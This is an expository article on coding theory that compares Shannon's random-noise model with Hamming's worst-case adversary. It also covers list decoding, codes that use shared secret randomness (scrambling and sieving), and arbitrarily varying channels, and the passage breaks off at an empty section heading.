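# Adversary models between random noise and omniscient corruption

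## Random noise, worst-case corruption and the gap between them

An error-correcting code lets a receiver recover a message even if some of the transmitted symbols change on the way. The sender turns the message, a string of k bits, into a longer string of n bits, called the codeword. The codeword travels through a channel, such as a phone line, a radio link or a disk that someone reads years later. The channel may alter the codeword, and the receiver tries to recover the message from what arrives. The code is the set of all codewords together with the rule that assigns them to messages, and its rate is k/n.

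The simplest example is a code that repeats every bit three times, so 0 becomes 000 and 1 becomes 111. Its rate is one third. The receiver takes a majority vote and reads 010 as 0. The Hamming distance between two strings is the number of positions in which they differ. Since 000 and 111 are at distance 3, a received word with one flipped bit is still closer to the word that was sent, but a word with two flipped bits is closer to the other one and is decoded incorrectly.

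Suppose a sender encodes 100 bits by repeating each one three times, which makes a codeword of 300 bits. If the channel flips every bit independently with probability 0.1, a message bit comes out wrong when at least two of its three copies flip. This happens with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, so the receiver gets about three message bits wrong on average. An adversary who can choose which 30 bits to flip will flip two copies of each of 15 message bits and make all 15 wrong. The adversary needs only two flips, less than one percent of the codeword, to make one message bit wrong. The error fraction p, the largest share of symbols that the channel may alter, is 0.1 in both cases (on average for random noise), but the adversary causes about five times as many message errors.

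### Two models of error

Claude Shannon's model of 1948 is the random one: each bit flips independently with probability p. Threefold repetition makes it look as if reliability must cost rate, since the obvious way to reduce the error probability is to repeat more often, and then the rate sinks towards zero. Shannon proved that this is wrong. For every rate below a certain threshold there are codes whose error probability goes to zero as the codewords get longer, and above the threshold every code fails almost always. The threshold is the capacity, and for independent flips it equals 1 - H(p), where

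H(p) = -p log₂ p - (1 - p) log₂(1 - p)

is the binary entropy function. H(p) measures, in bits, the uncertainty about a coin that lands heads with probability p. It is 0 when p = 0 and 1 when p = 1/2. At p = 0.1 it is 0.469, so the capacity is 0.531.

The formula comes from counting. About 2^(H(p)n) strings lie within distance pn of a given codeword, and random noise nearly always produces a string close to the edge of that ball. A code of rate R has 2^(Rn) codewords, and since there are only 2^n strings in all, their balls can be mostly disjoint only if R is at most 1 - H(p). Codewords picked at random come close to this limit. Given the received word, the expected number of wrong codewords within distance pn is about 2^((R - 1 + H(p))n), which goes to zero as n grows whenever R is below capacity.

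Richard Hamming's 1950 model drops probability. The channel may produce any pattern of at most pn flips, and the receiver must recover the message every time. The channel can be pictured as an omniscient adversary who knows the code, the message and the whole codeword before choosing the errors. The model is attractive because it assumes nothing about the noise except its amount, whereas a code designed for one kind of noise can fail on another. Guruswami and Smith (2018), in *Optimal Rate Code Constructions for Computationally Simple Channels*, give the example of concatenated codes, some of which run close to capacity when flips are independent but fail when the same errors arrive in long bursts.

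Hamming's guarantee of unique decoding, where the receiver must return only the correct message, requires a minimum distance above 2pn. If two codewords differ in 2pn positions or fewer, the adversary can flip half of those positions. The resulting string lies within pn flips of both codewords, so the receiver cannot know which one the sender transmitted, and any decoding rule will be wrong for one of them. If every two codewords are more than 2pn apart, no string lies within pn flips of more than one codeword, and the receiver can safely take the nearest. Threefold repetition, for example, has minimum distance 3 and corrects one flip per block.

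Shannon's codes do not need this much distance between codewords. A typical random linear code of rate one half, where "linear" means that the bitwise sum of two codewords is again a codeword, can correct random flips up to p of about 0.11, where 1 - H(p) falls to one half. Yet every codeword has a neighbour only about 0.11n away, so about 0.055n well-placed flips are enough to make decoding fail. Such harmful patterns are an exponentially small share of all patterns of that size, so random noise almost never produces one, but an adversary who knows the code can choose one deliberately.

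### What the worst case costs

How high a rate is possible when codewords must be 2pn apart? Nobody knows, even for binary codes.

The best general lower bound on the rate is the Gilbert-Varshamov bound of the 1950s. It is proved by picking any string as a codeword, crossing out every string too close to it, and repeating with the remaining strings until none are left. For a minimum distance of δn, each pick crosses out at most about 2^(H(δ)n) strings, so the resulting code has rate at least 1 - H(δ). With δ = 2p this gives 1 - H(2p), which is 0.278 at p = 0.1. Alrabiah and Guruswami (2026), in *Binary code rate bounds via classical-quantum channels*, note that no one has since found a better asymptotic lower bound for binary codes. Yuan and Zhu (2026), in *A Θ(n)-Multiplicative Improvement of the Gilbert-Varshamov Bound for Linear and Quantum Codes*, showed that linear codes can have more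 codewords than the bound guarantees by a factor proportional to n, but this adds only about (log₂ n)/n to the rate, which tends to zero as n grows.

The strongest general upper bounds come from a linear program that Philippe Delsarte introduced in 1973. It limits the size of a code using inequalities that the distribution of distances between pairs of codewords must satisfy. McEliece, Rodemich, Rumsey and Welch used it in 1977 to prove two bounds. The simpler one, H(1/2 - √(δ(1 - δ))), gives 0.469 at δ = 0.2, the distance needed for p = 0.1, and the more elaborate one gives 0.461.

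Those figures went unchanged for almost fifty years, then improved several times in 2026. An internal OpenAI model found a bound of 0.460 at this distance. Alrabiah and Guruswami improved on both 1977 bounds with a separate approach that uses quantum channels. *The Honeycomb Framework for Code Bounds* (Gay, Jeronimo and Liu, 2026) lowered the figure to about 0.459. In October, *The Rate of the Delsarte Bound for Binary Codes and Spheres* (Salmon, 2026) determined the exact asymptotic value of Delsarte's program, which is also about 0.459 at this distance, so a substantially lower bound will need a stronger method.

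At p = 0.1, random noise permits a rate of 0.531, while the best rate against an omniscient adversary is between 0.278 and 0.459. The table gives the same comparison for other error fractions, using Salmon's values for the upper bound where the best rate is unknown.

| Error fraction p | Random flips: capacity 1 - H(p) | Omniscient adversary: rate known to be possible | Omniscient adversary: upper bound |
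|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.831 | 0.714 | 0.825 |
| 0.05 | 0.714 | 0.531 | 0.693 |
| 0.1 | 0.531 | 0.278 | 0.459 |
| 0.125 | 0.456 | 0.189 | 0.350 |
| 0.25 | 0.189 | 0 | 0 |

At small error fractions, the proven loss is small. For p = 0.025, the upper bound is only 0.006 below capacity, so most of the apparent gap there could reflect what we don't yet know. Alrabiah and Guruswami raise the open question of whether every linear code with minimum distance δn can correct nearly δn random flips with high probability. If so, the Gilbert-Varshamov bound is exactly right for linear codes, and replacing random noise with an omniscient adversary lowers their best possible rate by as much as doubling the noise would.

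At p = 0.25, worst-case corruption forces the rate to zero if decoding must be unique. Unique decoding would need codewords more than n/2 apart, but the average distance in a large code is at most about n/2. This is because at most about half of all pairs of codewords can differ in any one position, the maximum being reached when half the codewords have a 0 there and half have a 1. The Plotkin bound is based on this idea. It caps the rate at 1 - 2δ, where δ is the relative distance, so the rate is zero from δ = 1/2 onwards. Random noise of the same strength leaves a capacity of 0.189, and the capacity is positive for every p below 1/2.

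Random and worst-case corruption also differ for erasures, where a symbol arrives as a blank and the receiver knows which positions are missing. If a random fraction p of the symbols is erased, the capacity is 1 - p. An adversary who chooses which pn symbols to erase can hide every difference between two codewords that differ in pn or fewer positions, so the minimum distance must exceed pn, half of what flips require. Sarwate (2025), in *Communication against restricted adversaries*, gives an upper bound of 1 - 2p on the capacity against an omniscient adversary. When a tenth of the symbols are erased, the random capacity is 0.9 and the omniscient capacity is at most 0.8. The tighter linear-programming bound lowers that limit to 0.693, and Gilbert-Varshamov codes achieve a rate of 0.531.

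### List decoding

Much of this loss comes from requiring the receiver to return a single answer. In the late 1950s Peter Elias and John Wozencraft proposed letting the receiver return a short list of candidates, so that decoding succeeds if the true message is on the list. A code is (p, L)-list decodable if no string has more than L codewords within distance pn. Unique decoding is the case L = 1.

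With this one change, rates up to 1 - H(p) become possible against worst-case errors. The argument again counts over random codes. Let the rate be R = 1 - H(p) - ε. The chance that one random codeword falls within distance pn of a fixed string is about 2^(-(1 - H(p))n). A list limited to L candidates overflows at that string only if L + 1 codewords all fall that close. There are about 2^(R(L + 1)n) ways to choose those codewords and 2^n possible strings, so the expected number of overflows is about 2^((1 - ε(L + 1))n). This goes to zero once L + 1 exceeds 1/ε, so a list of roughly 1/ε candidates is enough, and its length does not grow with n. Above 1 - H(p), list decoding fails because the lists become exponentially long.

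At p = 0.1 and rate 0.5, the slack ε is about 0.031, and lists of 32 suffice. The omniscient adversary could keep the rate of unique decoding below 0.459, but with list decoding it can leave the receiver with at most 32 candidates. Picking the right one takes five bits of information, regardless of the message's length.

Against an omniscient adversary, the sender cannot close the gap by adding a short, fixed checksum and having the receiver discard every candidate that fails it. The message, checksum and redundancy together form another code, the adversary knows that code, and the 2pn requirement still applies to it. The five bits would have to depend on something the adversary could not take into account when choosing the errors. Most ways of getting back to 1 - H(p) supply something of this kind.

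The counting argument shows that good list-decodable codes exist, but not how to decode them in reasonable time. Guruswami and Smith describe efficient binary constructions at the optimal rate as a major open problem.

### Adversaries in between

Real interference often fits neither model. *Codes for Adversaries* (Dey, Jaggi and colleagues, 2024), a monograph on the models between the two, argues that for several existing and emerging communication systems Shannon's view may be too optimistic and Hamming's too pessimistic. An intermediate model usually starts from Hamming's adversary and takes away one of its several advantages, which are largely independent of each other.

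The most studied difference between adversary models is what the adversary knows. Sarwate lists the message, all or part of the codeword, and the random bits that the sender or receiver uses. An omniscient adversary knows the message and the whole codeword. An oblivious adversary may know the message but must choose the errors without seeing the codeword or the randomness behind it. Other adversaries see a noisy copy of the codeword, or part of it. If the adversary may know or even choose the message, the code must work for every message, but if the message is random and hidden, the code need only work for nearly all of them.

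The adversary is always assumed to know the code. This convention is strict but hard to avoid, because one encoder and one decoder must work against every adversary in a given class, including those designed to attack that code. The parties must therefore put anything they want to hide into random bits.

Adversary models also differ in when the adversary sees each symbol. An omniscient adversary reads the whole codeword before deciding what to change. A causal, or online, adversary must decide whether to change each symbol as it passes, having seen only that symbol and the earlier ones. A delayed adversary sees each symbol only after deciding whether to change it.

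One can also limit the adversary's computation without limiting what it sees. Hamming's adversary finds the nearest wrong codeword instantly, even in a long code where the search might take longer than the age of the universe. Guruswami and Smith study channels that see the whole codeword but must compute the errors with a circuit of size at most N^c, where N is the codeword length and c is a constant fixed in advance. They reason that natural processes may be erratic but not computationally intensive. Apart from the fully adversarial channel, they know of no model in information theory that needs circuits of more than linear size. In a related model, the channel reads the codeword once, from start to finish, and can store only a limited number of bits.

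Finally, models limit the adversary to a budget, p, because an adversary free to change every symbol could replace the codeword with a different valid one. Hamming's model strictly caps the number of changes at pn, while Guruswami and Smith also allow channels that stay within that cap only with high probability.

### Who knows the random bits

Because the code is public, the sender and receiver can be unpredictable to the adversary only by using random bits, and the results depend heavily on who knows those bits.

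Shared secret randomness is a set of random bits that the sender and receiver know and the adversary does not, such as a key exchanged beforehand. The sender and receiver can use these bits to pick a code from a large family, so that the adversary knows the family but not which code is in use. This arrangement is the most powerful but also the most demanding, because they first need a safe way to agree on the bits.

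A stochastic code uses private randomness, which requires no prior agreement between sender and receiver. The sender draws fresh random bits while encoding, so each message has many possible codewords, and the receiver must decode without knowing the bits. How much an adversary knows about these bits depends on what it sees. An oblivious adversary knows nothing about them, but one that reads the whole codeword may be able to infer them.

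A public seed is a string of random bits, drawn once, that everybody can read, including the adversary. It doesn't help against an omniscient adversary with unlimited computing power, because the seed determines an ordinary code, which the adversary can search for its weakest spot. The seed can help only if this search is too hard to carry out. Unlike a public key in cryptography, which has a matching secret key, a public seed involves no secret.

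## Secret randomness shared by sender and receiver

If the sender and receiver share secret random bits, the best rate rises back to 1 - H(p), even when the adversary is otherwise omniscient and has unlimited computing power. Decoding is unique, and the probability that it fails goes to zero as codewords get longer. This holds for every p below 1/2, including values from 1/4 up, where the rate would be zero without the secret bits.

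Even with a shared secret, the rate cannot exceed the capacity against random bit flips. The adversary can always choose to flip bits at random, and sharing a secret does not raise that capacity.

Two techniques reach this rate. Scrambling uses the secret to spread the adversary's errors randomly, so a code designed for random noise can correct them. In sieving, the receiver list-decodes the word as received and uses the secret to pick the true message from the list.

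### Scrambling

Lipton (1994) showed in *A new approach to information theory* that, when the sender and receiver share secret random bits, codes that are good only on average can suffice in the worst case, provided the channel can carry out only feasible computations. Micali, Peikert and colleagues point out in *Optimal Error Correction Against Computationally Bounded Noise* that the method also works against an unlimited adversary if the parties share enough secret bits, so the computational limit affects only the length of the secret.

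Let C be a public code that corrects random flips at a rate close to 1 - H(p). The secret consists of a random permutation π of the n positions and a random string Δ of n bits, the offset. The symbol ⊕ stands for adding two strings bit by bit without carrying, so adding a 1 flips a bit and adding the same string twice changes nothing. To send the message m, the sender computes C(m), moves its bits to new positions according to π, and adds the offset:

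c = π(C(m)) ⊕ Δ

The adversary sees c and adds an error pattern e, which has a 1 at every position it wants to flip. The receiver gets c ⊕ e, adds Δ again to remove it, and moves the bits back:

π⁻¹(c ⊕ e ⊕ Δ) = π⁻¹(π(C(m)) ⊕ e) = C(m) ⊕ π⁻¹(e)

The last step holds because shuffling the sum of two strings gives the same result as shuffling both strings in the same way and then adding them. The receiver now has the original codeword plus the error pattern π⁻¹(e), which has as many 1s as e but in different places.

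Those places are random if the adversary chose e without any information about π, and the offset guarantees this. For any fixed message and permutation, the 2^n possible offsets produce 2^n different transmitted words, all equally likely. So c is a uniformly random string whatever π is, and an adversary who sees c learns nothing about π, however much computing power it has. It can choose e based on the code, the message and c, but all of these are independent of π. If e has w ones, π⁻¹(e) is therefore equally likely to be any string with w ones.

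This differs slightly from Shannon's noise, in which the number of flips varies. Smith (2006), in *Scrambling Adversarial Errors Using Few Random Bits*, explains why the difference is harmless. Independent flips produce exactly pn errors with probability of order 1/√n. A code that fails with probability f against independent flips therefore fails with probability at most on the order of f√n when there are exactly pn errors. For good codes this bound still goes to zero, because f shrinks much faster than √n grows. With fewer than pn errors, decoding is nearly always easier.

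### A worked example

Suppose a 1,000-bit codeword is divided into 50 blocks of 20 bits. A small code protects each block and can correct up to 4 flips in it. A second code, which runs across the blocks, repairs blocks that are still wrong. The adversary may flip 100 bits. If it knows which positions belong to which block, it can put 5 flips into each of 20 blocks, one more than the small code can correct.

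After scrambling, the 100 flips land at random, 2 per block on average. The probability that a given block receives 5 or more is 0.041, so about 2 of the 50 blocks fail.

Scrambling allows a much higher rate, because repairing t wrong blocks takes at least 2t blocks of redundancy. Without scrambling, the second code must survive 20 ruined blocks, so it must use at least 40 of the 50 blocks for redundancy, which leaves at most 10 for the message. With scrambling, a second code that repairs 8 wrong blocks succeeds more than 99.9 percent of the time and needs only about 16 blocks of redundancy.

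The example also shows why the permutation alone is not enough. Suppose the sender leaves out the offset, the adversary knows the message, and the codeword for that message has ones in only 20 of the 50 blocks, ten in each. The adversary doesn't know where any particular bit went, but it knows that every 1 in the transmitted word came from one of those 20 blocks, since the other 30 contain only zeros. If it flips 100 of the 200 ones, each of the 20 blocks receives 5 flips on average, and about 12 of them fail, which is more than the second code can repair. An offset without a permutation also fails, because the adversary can ruin a block by flipping any 5 of its bits without knowing their values.

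### Sieving

Sieving starts from list decoding, which leaves the receiver with several candidates. The receiver can identify the right one with an authentication tag, which is a checksum that depends on a secret key, but not with a fixed checksum.

The sender computes a short tag t from the message x and the secret key, then encodes the pair (x, t) with a public list-decodable code. The receiver list-decodes to get at most L candidate pairs, recomputes the tag for each candidate message, and accepts the message whose tag matches. The adversary flips at most pn bits, so the true pair is always on the list, and its tag always matches. Decoding can fail only if a wrong candidate also has a valid tag.

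Let γ be the forgery probability, the highest probability with which someone who has seen one valid pair but not the key can produce a valid pair for a different message. At most L - 1 candidates on the list are wrong, and each is valid with probability at most γ. The probability that at least one of them is valid is no more than the sum of these, so

failure probability ≤ (L - 1)γ < Lγ

The adversary can choose the errors so that particular wrong candidates appear on the list. The bound covers this because γ already accounts for the best possible forgery. In effect, the adversary gets L - 1 attempts at forging a tag, and the receiver can make γ small enough for all of them to fail.

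A standard tag, which Smith uses in the proof, shows how few secret bits this takes. The key consists of two random elements a and b of a finite field with 2^s elements, a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. For a message with bits x₁ to x_k, the tag is

t = x₁a + x₂a² + ... + x_k a^k + b

Someone who sees the message and the tag learns nothing about a, because b is random and for every possible a exactly one b gives the same tag. A wrong message x' with a claimed tag t' passes only if the two polynomials, evaluated at a, differ by exactly t - t'. This is a polynomial equation in a of degree at most k, so at most k of the 2^s possible values of a satisfy it, and γ is at most k/2^s.

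For p = 0.1 and rate 0.5, lists of 32 candidates are enough. Suppose the codeword has a million bits, the message has half a million, and the parties want to fail less than once in a million transmissions. With s = 44, γ is about 2.8 × 10⁻⁸, and 31 wrong candidates give a failure probability of at most 0.9 × 10⁻⁶. The tag takes up 44 bits of the codeword, which hardly affects the rate, and the secret key is 88 bits long.

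### How many secret bits

Langberg (2004), in *Private codes or Succinct random codes that are (almost) perfect*, gave the name "private codes" to codes that rely on a shared secret, and showed that the number of secret bits they need is proportional to log n. Bauwens and Zimand (2020), in *Universal codes in the shared-randomness model for channels with general distortion capabilities*, trace the idea to Shannon, who studied such codes in 1958 as "random codes".

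Langberg's construction used the key to select a secret subset of the codewords of a public code, and the proof was fairly complicated. Smith replaced it with the tag argument above. Micali and colleagues credit Smith with observing that the two approaches are closely related, since the codewords with valid tags under a given key form such a secret subset.

Part of the lower bound comes from an adversary that guesses the key. It guesses an r-bit key correctly with probability 2^(-r), and then faces an ordinary code whose weaknesses it can find. If the rate is higher than any ordinary code can sustain, the attack will then often succeed. So the failure probability cannot be much below 2^(-r), and making it as small as 1/n takes about log₂ n secret bits.

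Scrambling needs a far longer key. There are n! permutations of n positions, so choosing one at random takes log₂(n!) bits, roughly n log₂ n, and the offset takes another n bits. For the 1,000-bit codeword above, the key is about 9,500 bits long.

Smith showed that most of the randomness in the permutation is unnecessary. The permutation can instead come from a smaller family that is almost t-wise independent, which means that any t positions end up almost as they would under a fully random permutation, though larger sets of positions may not. This is enough for a code like the one in the example, with short blocks and a second code across them. Decoding goes wrong only if too many blocks fail, and one can bound the probability of that by looking at a limited number of blocks at a time. If each block has b bits, any t/b blocks involve only t positions, so the probability that all of them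 fail is nearly as small as under a fully random permutation. One block's failure also makes the others slightly less likely to fail, because the total number of flips is fixed and a failed block contains more than its share, which leaves fewer for the rest.

The table compares the methods, with the million-bit codeword as an example.

| Method | Secret bits | For n = 1,000,000 | Polynomial-time decoding |
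|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambling, fully random permutation | about n log₂ n | 19.5 million | yes |
| Scrambling, limited-independence permutation | n plus a smaller term | just over 1 million | yes |
| Sieving | proportional to log n | 88 | not known for every p |

A polynomial-time algorithm can still be impractical if its running time involves large constants. In Smith's analysis, a code whose rate is within δ of capacity needs blocks of about 24 log₂(1/δ)/δ² bits, and the receiver decodes each block by exhaustive search. At δ = 0.1, a block has about 8,000 bits, which makes exhaustive search impractical. Newer codes for random flips, such as polar codes, do not need exhaustive search. They can be used with a fully random permutation, but Smith's proof for the shorter key applies only to codes built from blocks.

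The logarithmic key of sieving also depends on the adversary being able only to flip bits. Bauwens and Zimand consider adversaries that may distort the codeword in any way, subject to a limit on how many codewords could have led to the same received string. The receiver knows which distortions are possible, but the sender does not, so one encoder has to work for all of them. If the adversary sees the codeword, the parties need a number of shared bits proportional to n, but a number proportional to log n is again enough if the adversary must act without seeing it.

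### Efficient decoding with a short key

Sieving is only as fast as the list decoding it relies on. When Smith compared the methods in 2006, efficient binary list decoding near the optimal rate was possible only for p close to 0 or 1/2. For other values of p, the best efficient private code was scrambling, with a key slightly longer than the codeword. Smith (2009) asked in *What can cryptography do for coding theory?* whether efficient codes at rate 1 - H(p) could use only o(n) secret bits, a number that becomes negligible compared with n. Guruswami and Smith still listed the question as open in 2016.

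Shortening the offset does not solve the problem. If the whole key had only n/100 bits, an adversary with unlimited computing power who knows the message could try all 2^(n/100) keys and see which turn C(m) into the transmitted word. Since there are 2^n possible words, usually only one key would fit, revealing the permutation. Under a computational assumption, the parties can avoid this by stretching a short secret with a pseudorandom generator, because the search is then too hard for an adversary with limited computing power.

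Without such an assumption, no efficient binary code with o(n) secret bits seems to be known for every p. Efficient list decoding of binary codes at rates near 1 - H(p) would provide one through sieving, but *Advances in List Decoding of Polynomial Codes* (2026) still describes this as a major open problem. The difficulty for sieving is the decoding. Finding a suitable code can take random bits, but those bits can be public. The algebraic constructions in *Randomness-Efficient Constructions of Capacity-Achieving List-Decodable Codes* (2026) need a number of random bits proportional to Ln, which matches earlier graph-based constructions and is far fewer than a uniformly random linear code needs.

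Conversely, an efficient private code with a key of about log n bits would give an efficient form of list decoding, although one in which the sender encodes with random bits. Bauwens and Zimand note that a receiver who does not know the key can try every key and list the results, and there are only polynomially many keys of this length. Achieving such a short key is therefore unlikely to be much easier than making progress on list decoding itself. The connection is weaker for keys that are longer but still o(n), because trying them all would take too long.

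Efficient codes are already known in other settings. When each symbol can take many values instead of two, *Time- and Space-Efficient List Decoding up to Capacity* (2026) gives codes with lists of constant length and a decoder that runs in nearly linear time, so sieving is fast. *Arbitrarily Varying Networks* (2016) constructs efficient codes with a negligible amount of shared secret for networks in which an adversary controls some of the links.

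### What the secret must satisfy

A reasonable objection is that a shared secret assumes away the problem, since parties who can reliably exchange secret bits could exchange the message the same way. Micali and colleagues raise a version of this objection. They argue that the parties must either meet in advance or agree on a key through a protocol that would itself have to cope with the noisy channel. Looking back in *Strong Codes For Weak Channels* (2010), Lipton calls it extremely important that later work removed the assumption of a shared secret.

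This objection carries less weight for sieving than for scrambling. The sieving key in the example has 88 bits and protects a message of half a million bits, so a safe way of exchanging the key would be of little use for sending the message. The key also contains no information about the message, and the parties can agree on it before the message exists. Only this last point applies to scrambling, where the key has 19.5 million bits. Two people who can exchange that many secret bits could have exchanged the message instead, if they had known it at the time.

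The proofs require less than permanent secrecy, but the key must be random and independent of everything the adversary knows. If j bits of the key leak, the failure probability rises by a factor of at most 2^j, because an adversary without the leak could have guessed those bits with probability 2^(-j). In the sieving example, a leak of 10 bits could raise the failure probability from one in a million to about one in a thousand, and a leak of 20 bits would leave no guarantee.

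The adversary must also not see the secret until it has chosen the errors. After that, the secret can become public without harming the decoding. Micali and colleagues describe a 2003 scheme by Guruswami in which the sender transmits a short hash of the message over a separate, noise-free line. The parties must keep the adversary from reading that line before it chooses the errors, either by keeping the line private or by delaying what they send on it.

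Smith gives a case in which the randomness does not have to be secret. Two parties hold n-bit strings that differ in at most pn places, such as two scans of the same iris. To help the other party correct the differences, one party draws a random permutation and publicly announces it, along with a summary of her permuted string that is about H(p)n bits long. The differences existed before she drew the permutation, so they cannot depend on it, and the errors look random to the decoder, as they do in scrambling.

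The parties need fresh secret bits for every message. If they scramble two codewords with the same key, the adversary can add the transmitted words, which cancels the offset and reveals something about the permutation before the adversary chooses its next errors. For this reason, *Achieving Shannon Capacity for Computationally Bounded Errors* (Lu, Silbak and Wichs, 2026) describes Lipton's codes as "one-time secure". The parties must also agree on which bits belong to which message. If a transmission goes missing without the receiver noticing, the receiver will apply the wrong bits to every later message and decode it incorrectly until the two resynchronize.

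## Arbitrarily varying channels

The codes of the previous section withstand an adversary that reads the whole codeword, but sender and receiver must exchange secret bits in advance. If the adversary cannot see the codeword, sender and receiver can often skip this exchange, because the sender can transmit the random bits over the same channel as the message. This method fails if the adversary can imitate the sender.

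The theory of such adversaries goes back to a 1960 paper by David Blackwell, Leo Breiman and Aram Thomasian, who introduced the arbitrarily varying channel. Each time the sender transmits a symbol x, the channel is in some state s, and the receiver gets the symbol y with probability W(y|x, s). Everyone knows W, and there are finitely many symbols and states. The adversary sets the state anew for every symbol, without seeing the codeword. Once it has fixed a state sequence, the channel acts on each symbol independently, so the probability of a received word is the product

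W(y₁|x₁, s₁) × W(y₂|x₂, s₂) × ... × W(yₙ|xₙ, sₙ)

Bit flips fit this model if s = 1 flips the bit and s = 0 leaves it unchanged. Erasures fit it if s = 1 replaces the symbol with a blank. The state can also represent unintentional interference. *Robust and adaptive communication under uncertain interference* (Sarwate, 2008) is motivated by wireless devices that share a frequency band with other transmitters whose behaviour is hard to model beforehand. With a code that works for every state sequence, the designer does not have to model that behaviour.

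### Communication as a game

Suppose first that the sender and receiver share secret random bits. Blackwell, Breiman and Thomasian treated communication as a zero-sum game in which one player chooses the states, the other chooses a code, and the first player wins if the receiver decodes incorrectly. The shared bits let the second player choose the code at random, which game theorists call a mixed strategy.

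For a fixed codeword length, both players have finitely many options, so von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. The best lottery over codes therefore has the same failure probability against the worst state sequence as the best single code has against the worst lottery over state sequences, if the code's designer knows that lottery. To prove that a rate is possible, it is enough to find a good code for each known lottery over state sequences. This is much closer to Shannon's problem, where the designer knows the statistics of the noise.

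The capacity with shared randomness turns out to be

C = max_P min_Q I(P, W_Q)

Here P is the distribution of the sender's symbols and Q is a distribution of states. W_Q is the ordinary noisy channel that results if the adversary draws every state independently from Q, so W_Q(y|x) is the sum of Q(s)W(y|x, s) over all states s. I is the mutual information, the number of bits by which seeing the received symbol reduces uncertainty about the sent one.

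The upper bound is the easy half of the proof. An adversary that draws its states from Q turns the channel into W_Q, and Shannon's theorem then limits the rate to the maximum of I(P, W_Q) over P. The adversary will choose the Q that minimizes this limit, which gives the formula with the minimum and maximum swapped. Both orders give the same value because mutual information is concave in P and convex in the channel. The other half of the proof shows that codes exist up to this rate, so an adversary free to arrange the states in any pattern does no more damage than the worst independent random noise.

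The 1960 theorem holds even if the adversary sees all earlier symbols, sent and received, before it sets the next state. An adversary that sees the current symbol can do far more harm.

### The adder channel

The standard example is a channel that adds the state to the sent symbol as ordinary numbers:

y = x + s, where x and s are each 0 or 1

The receiver gets 0, 1 or 2. A 0 means the sender transmitted 0, and a 2 means the sender transmitted 1. A 1 is ambiguous because it can come from 0 + 1 or 1 + 0.

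With shared randomness, the capacity is 1/2 bit per symbol. If the sender transmits zeros and ones equally often, half of the received symbols are ambiguous whatever the adversary does. When the adversary sets s = 1 with probability q, the mutual information is 1 - H(q)/2, which has a minimum of 1/2 at q = 1/2. If the adversary uses q = 1/2 and the sender transmits ones with probability r, the mutual information is H(r)/2, which has a maximum of 1/2 at r = 1/2.

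The secret offset from the previous section makes this rate achievable. Because the offset is random, each transmitted bit differs from the adversary's bit with probability 1/2, independently of the others, for any state sequence. The receiver treats every received 1 as an erasure, reads the other symbols correctly and removes the offset from them. The result is a random erasure channel that erases each bit with probability 1/2, so its capacity is 1/2.

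An adversary that saw each symbol as it passed could set s = 1 - x every time. The receiver would get only ones, so even unlimited shared randomness would be useless.

Without shared randomness, an adversary that sees nothing can also reduce the capacity to zero. It picks a message at random, encodes it with the public code and uses the resulting codeword x′ as its state sequence. If the sender's codeword is x, the receiver gets x + x′. For example, if the sender transmits 0110 and the adversary uses 0011, the receiver gets 0121, and it would get the same word if the two codewords were swapped. Even if the receiver can work out both codewords, it can't tell which one came from the sender.

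For any two different messages, the received word is the same whether the first is real and the second fake or the reverse, so the receiver is right in at most one of the two cases. With N equally likely messages, the adversary happens to choose the real one with probability 1/N, so the receiver fails with probability at least (1 - 1/N)/2. This bound is 1/4 for two messages and close to 1/2 for many. Longer codewords do not lower it, so the sender cannot reliably transmit even a single bit.

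Private randomness does not help the sender here, since the adversary can run the same encoder with its own random bits. A secret shared with the receiver helps because it hides which code they are using, so the adversary cannot produce a convincing fake transmission.

### Symmetrizability

The same attack works on any channel that the adversary can make symmetric between the real codeword and a fake one. It may not be able to feed the fake codeword into the channel directly, as it can on the adder channel, but it can translate each fake symbol x′ into a state by a random rule U(s|x′). A channel is symmetrizable if some rule U satisfies

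Σ_s U(s|x′) W(y|x, s) = Σ_s U(s|x) W(y|x′, s)

for all x, x′ and y. The left side is the probability that the receiver gets y when x is real and x′ is fake. The right side is the same probability with the roles exchanged. On the adder channel, the rule is simply s = x′.

If a channel is symmetrizable, its capacity without shared randomness is zero. Sarwate and Gastpar, in *Deterministic list codes for state-constrained arbitrarily varying channels*, credit Ericson with this result, and Csiszar and Narayan with the converse, that every other arbitrarily varying channel has positive capacity. The converse is harder to prove because it requires showing that where imitation fails, no other attack can reduce the capacity to zero.

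If the receiver may return two candidates, the capacity of the adder channel without shared randomness returns to 1/2. In general, as Sarwate explains, an adversary may imitate several senders at once, and the receiver's list must be longer than the number of senders the adversary can imitate. On the adder channel this number is one. The adversary therefore causes the whole loss, from 1/2 to zero, by leaving the receiver unable to tell which of two messages was sent.

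### Eliminating the shared randomness

Proofs with random codes can require an enormous amount of shared randomness. Ahlswede (1978), in *Elimination of Correlation in Random Codes for Arbitrarily Varying Channels*, considered this a serious drawback of the 1960 theorem. If the parties have no other channel, the sender must transmit which code was drawn before each message, and nobody had shown that the number of possible codes could be small enough to make this practical. Ahlswede's elimination technique solves the problem in two steps.

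The first step reduces the lottery to n² codes. It takes a random code that almost never fails, for any state sequence, and draws n² ordinary codes from it independently. For any one state sequence, the failure probability averaged over the drawn codes is a mean of n² independent numbers, each with a tiny expected value. The chance that this mean exceeds a fixed limit λ is less than e^(-λn²) once n is large enough. The number of state sequences grows only exponentially in n, much more slowly than this chance shrinks, so the mean will almost certainly stay within λ for all of them.

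For example, take two states, n = 1,000 and a random code that fails with probability below 0.001. The parties draw a million codes and want an average failure probability of at most 0.01. For one state sequence, the chance that the average exceeds 0.01 is below e^(-10,000). There are 2^1,000 state sequences, or about e^693, so the chance that it exceeds 0.01 for any of them is still below e^(-9,300). The parties can publish the million codes and use 20 secret bits to choose one. In general they need about 2 log₂ n secret bits, compared with n for the offset on the adder channel.

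In the second step, the sender transmits these bits, which give the number of the chosen code. If the channel allows any positive rate without shared randomness, the sender can use an ordinary code to send them in a short prefix, then encode the message with the chosen code. For a million symbols, the number has 40 bits. Even at a rate of 0.01, the prefix takes 4,000 symbols, less than half a percent of the transmission. As n grows, this share goes to zero, so the overall rate approaches the capacity with shared randomness.

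If all messages are equally likely, the sender doesn't need private random bits, because the first 40 bits of the message can select the code for the rest.

The adversary commits to its states without seeing any of the transmission, so it cannot learn the secret from the prefix. An adversary that could read the prefix before attacking the rest would know which code the sender was using. Dey and colleagues note more generally that once the adversary can deduce the encoder's random choices from the start of the codeword, it faces an ordinary deterministic code from then on. Codes against adversaries with a partial or noisy view therefore have to spread the randomness over the whole codeword.

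### All or nothing

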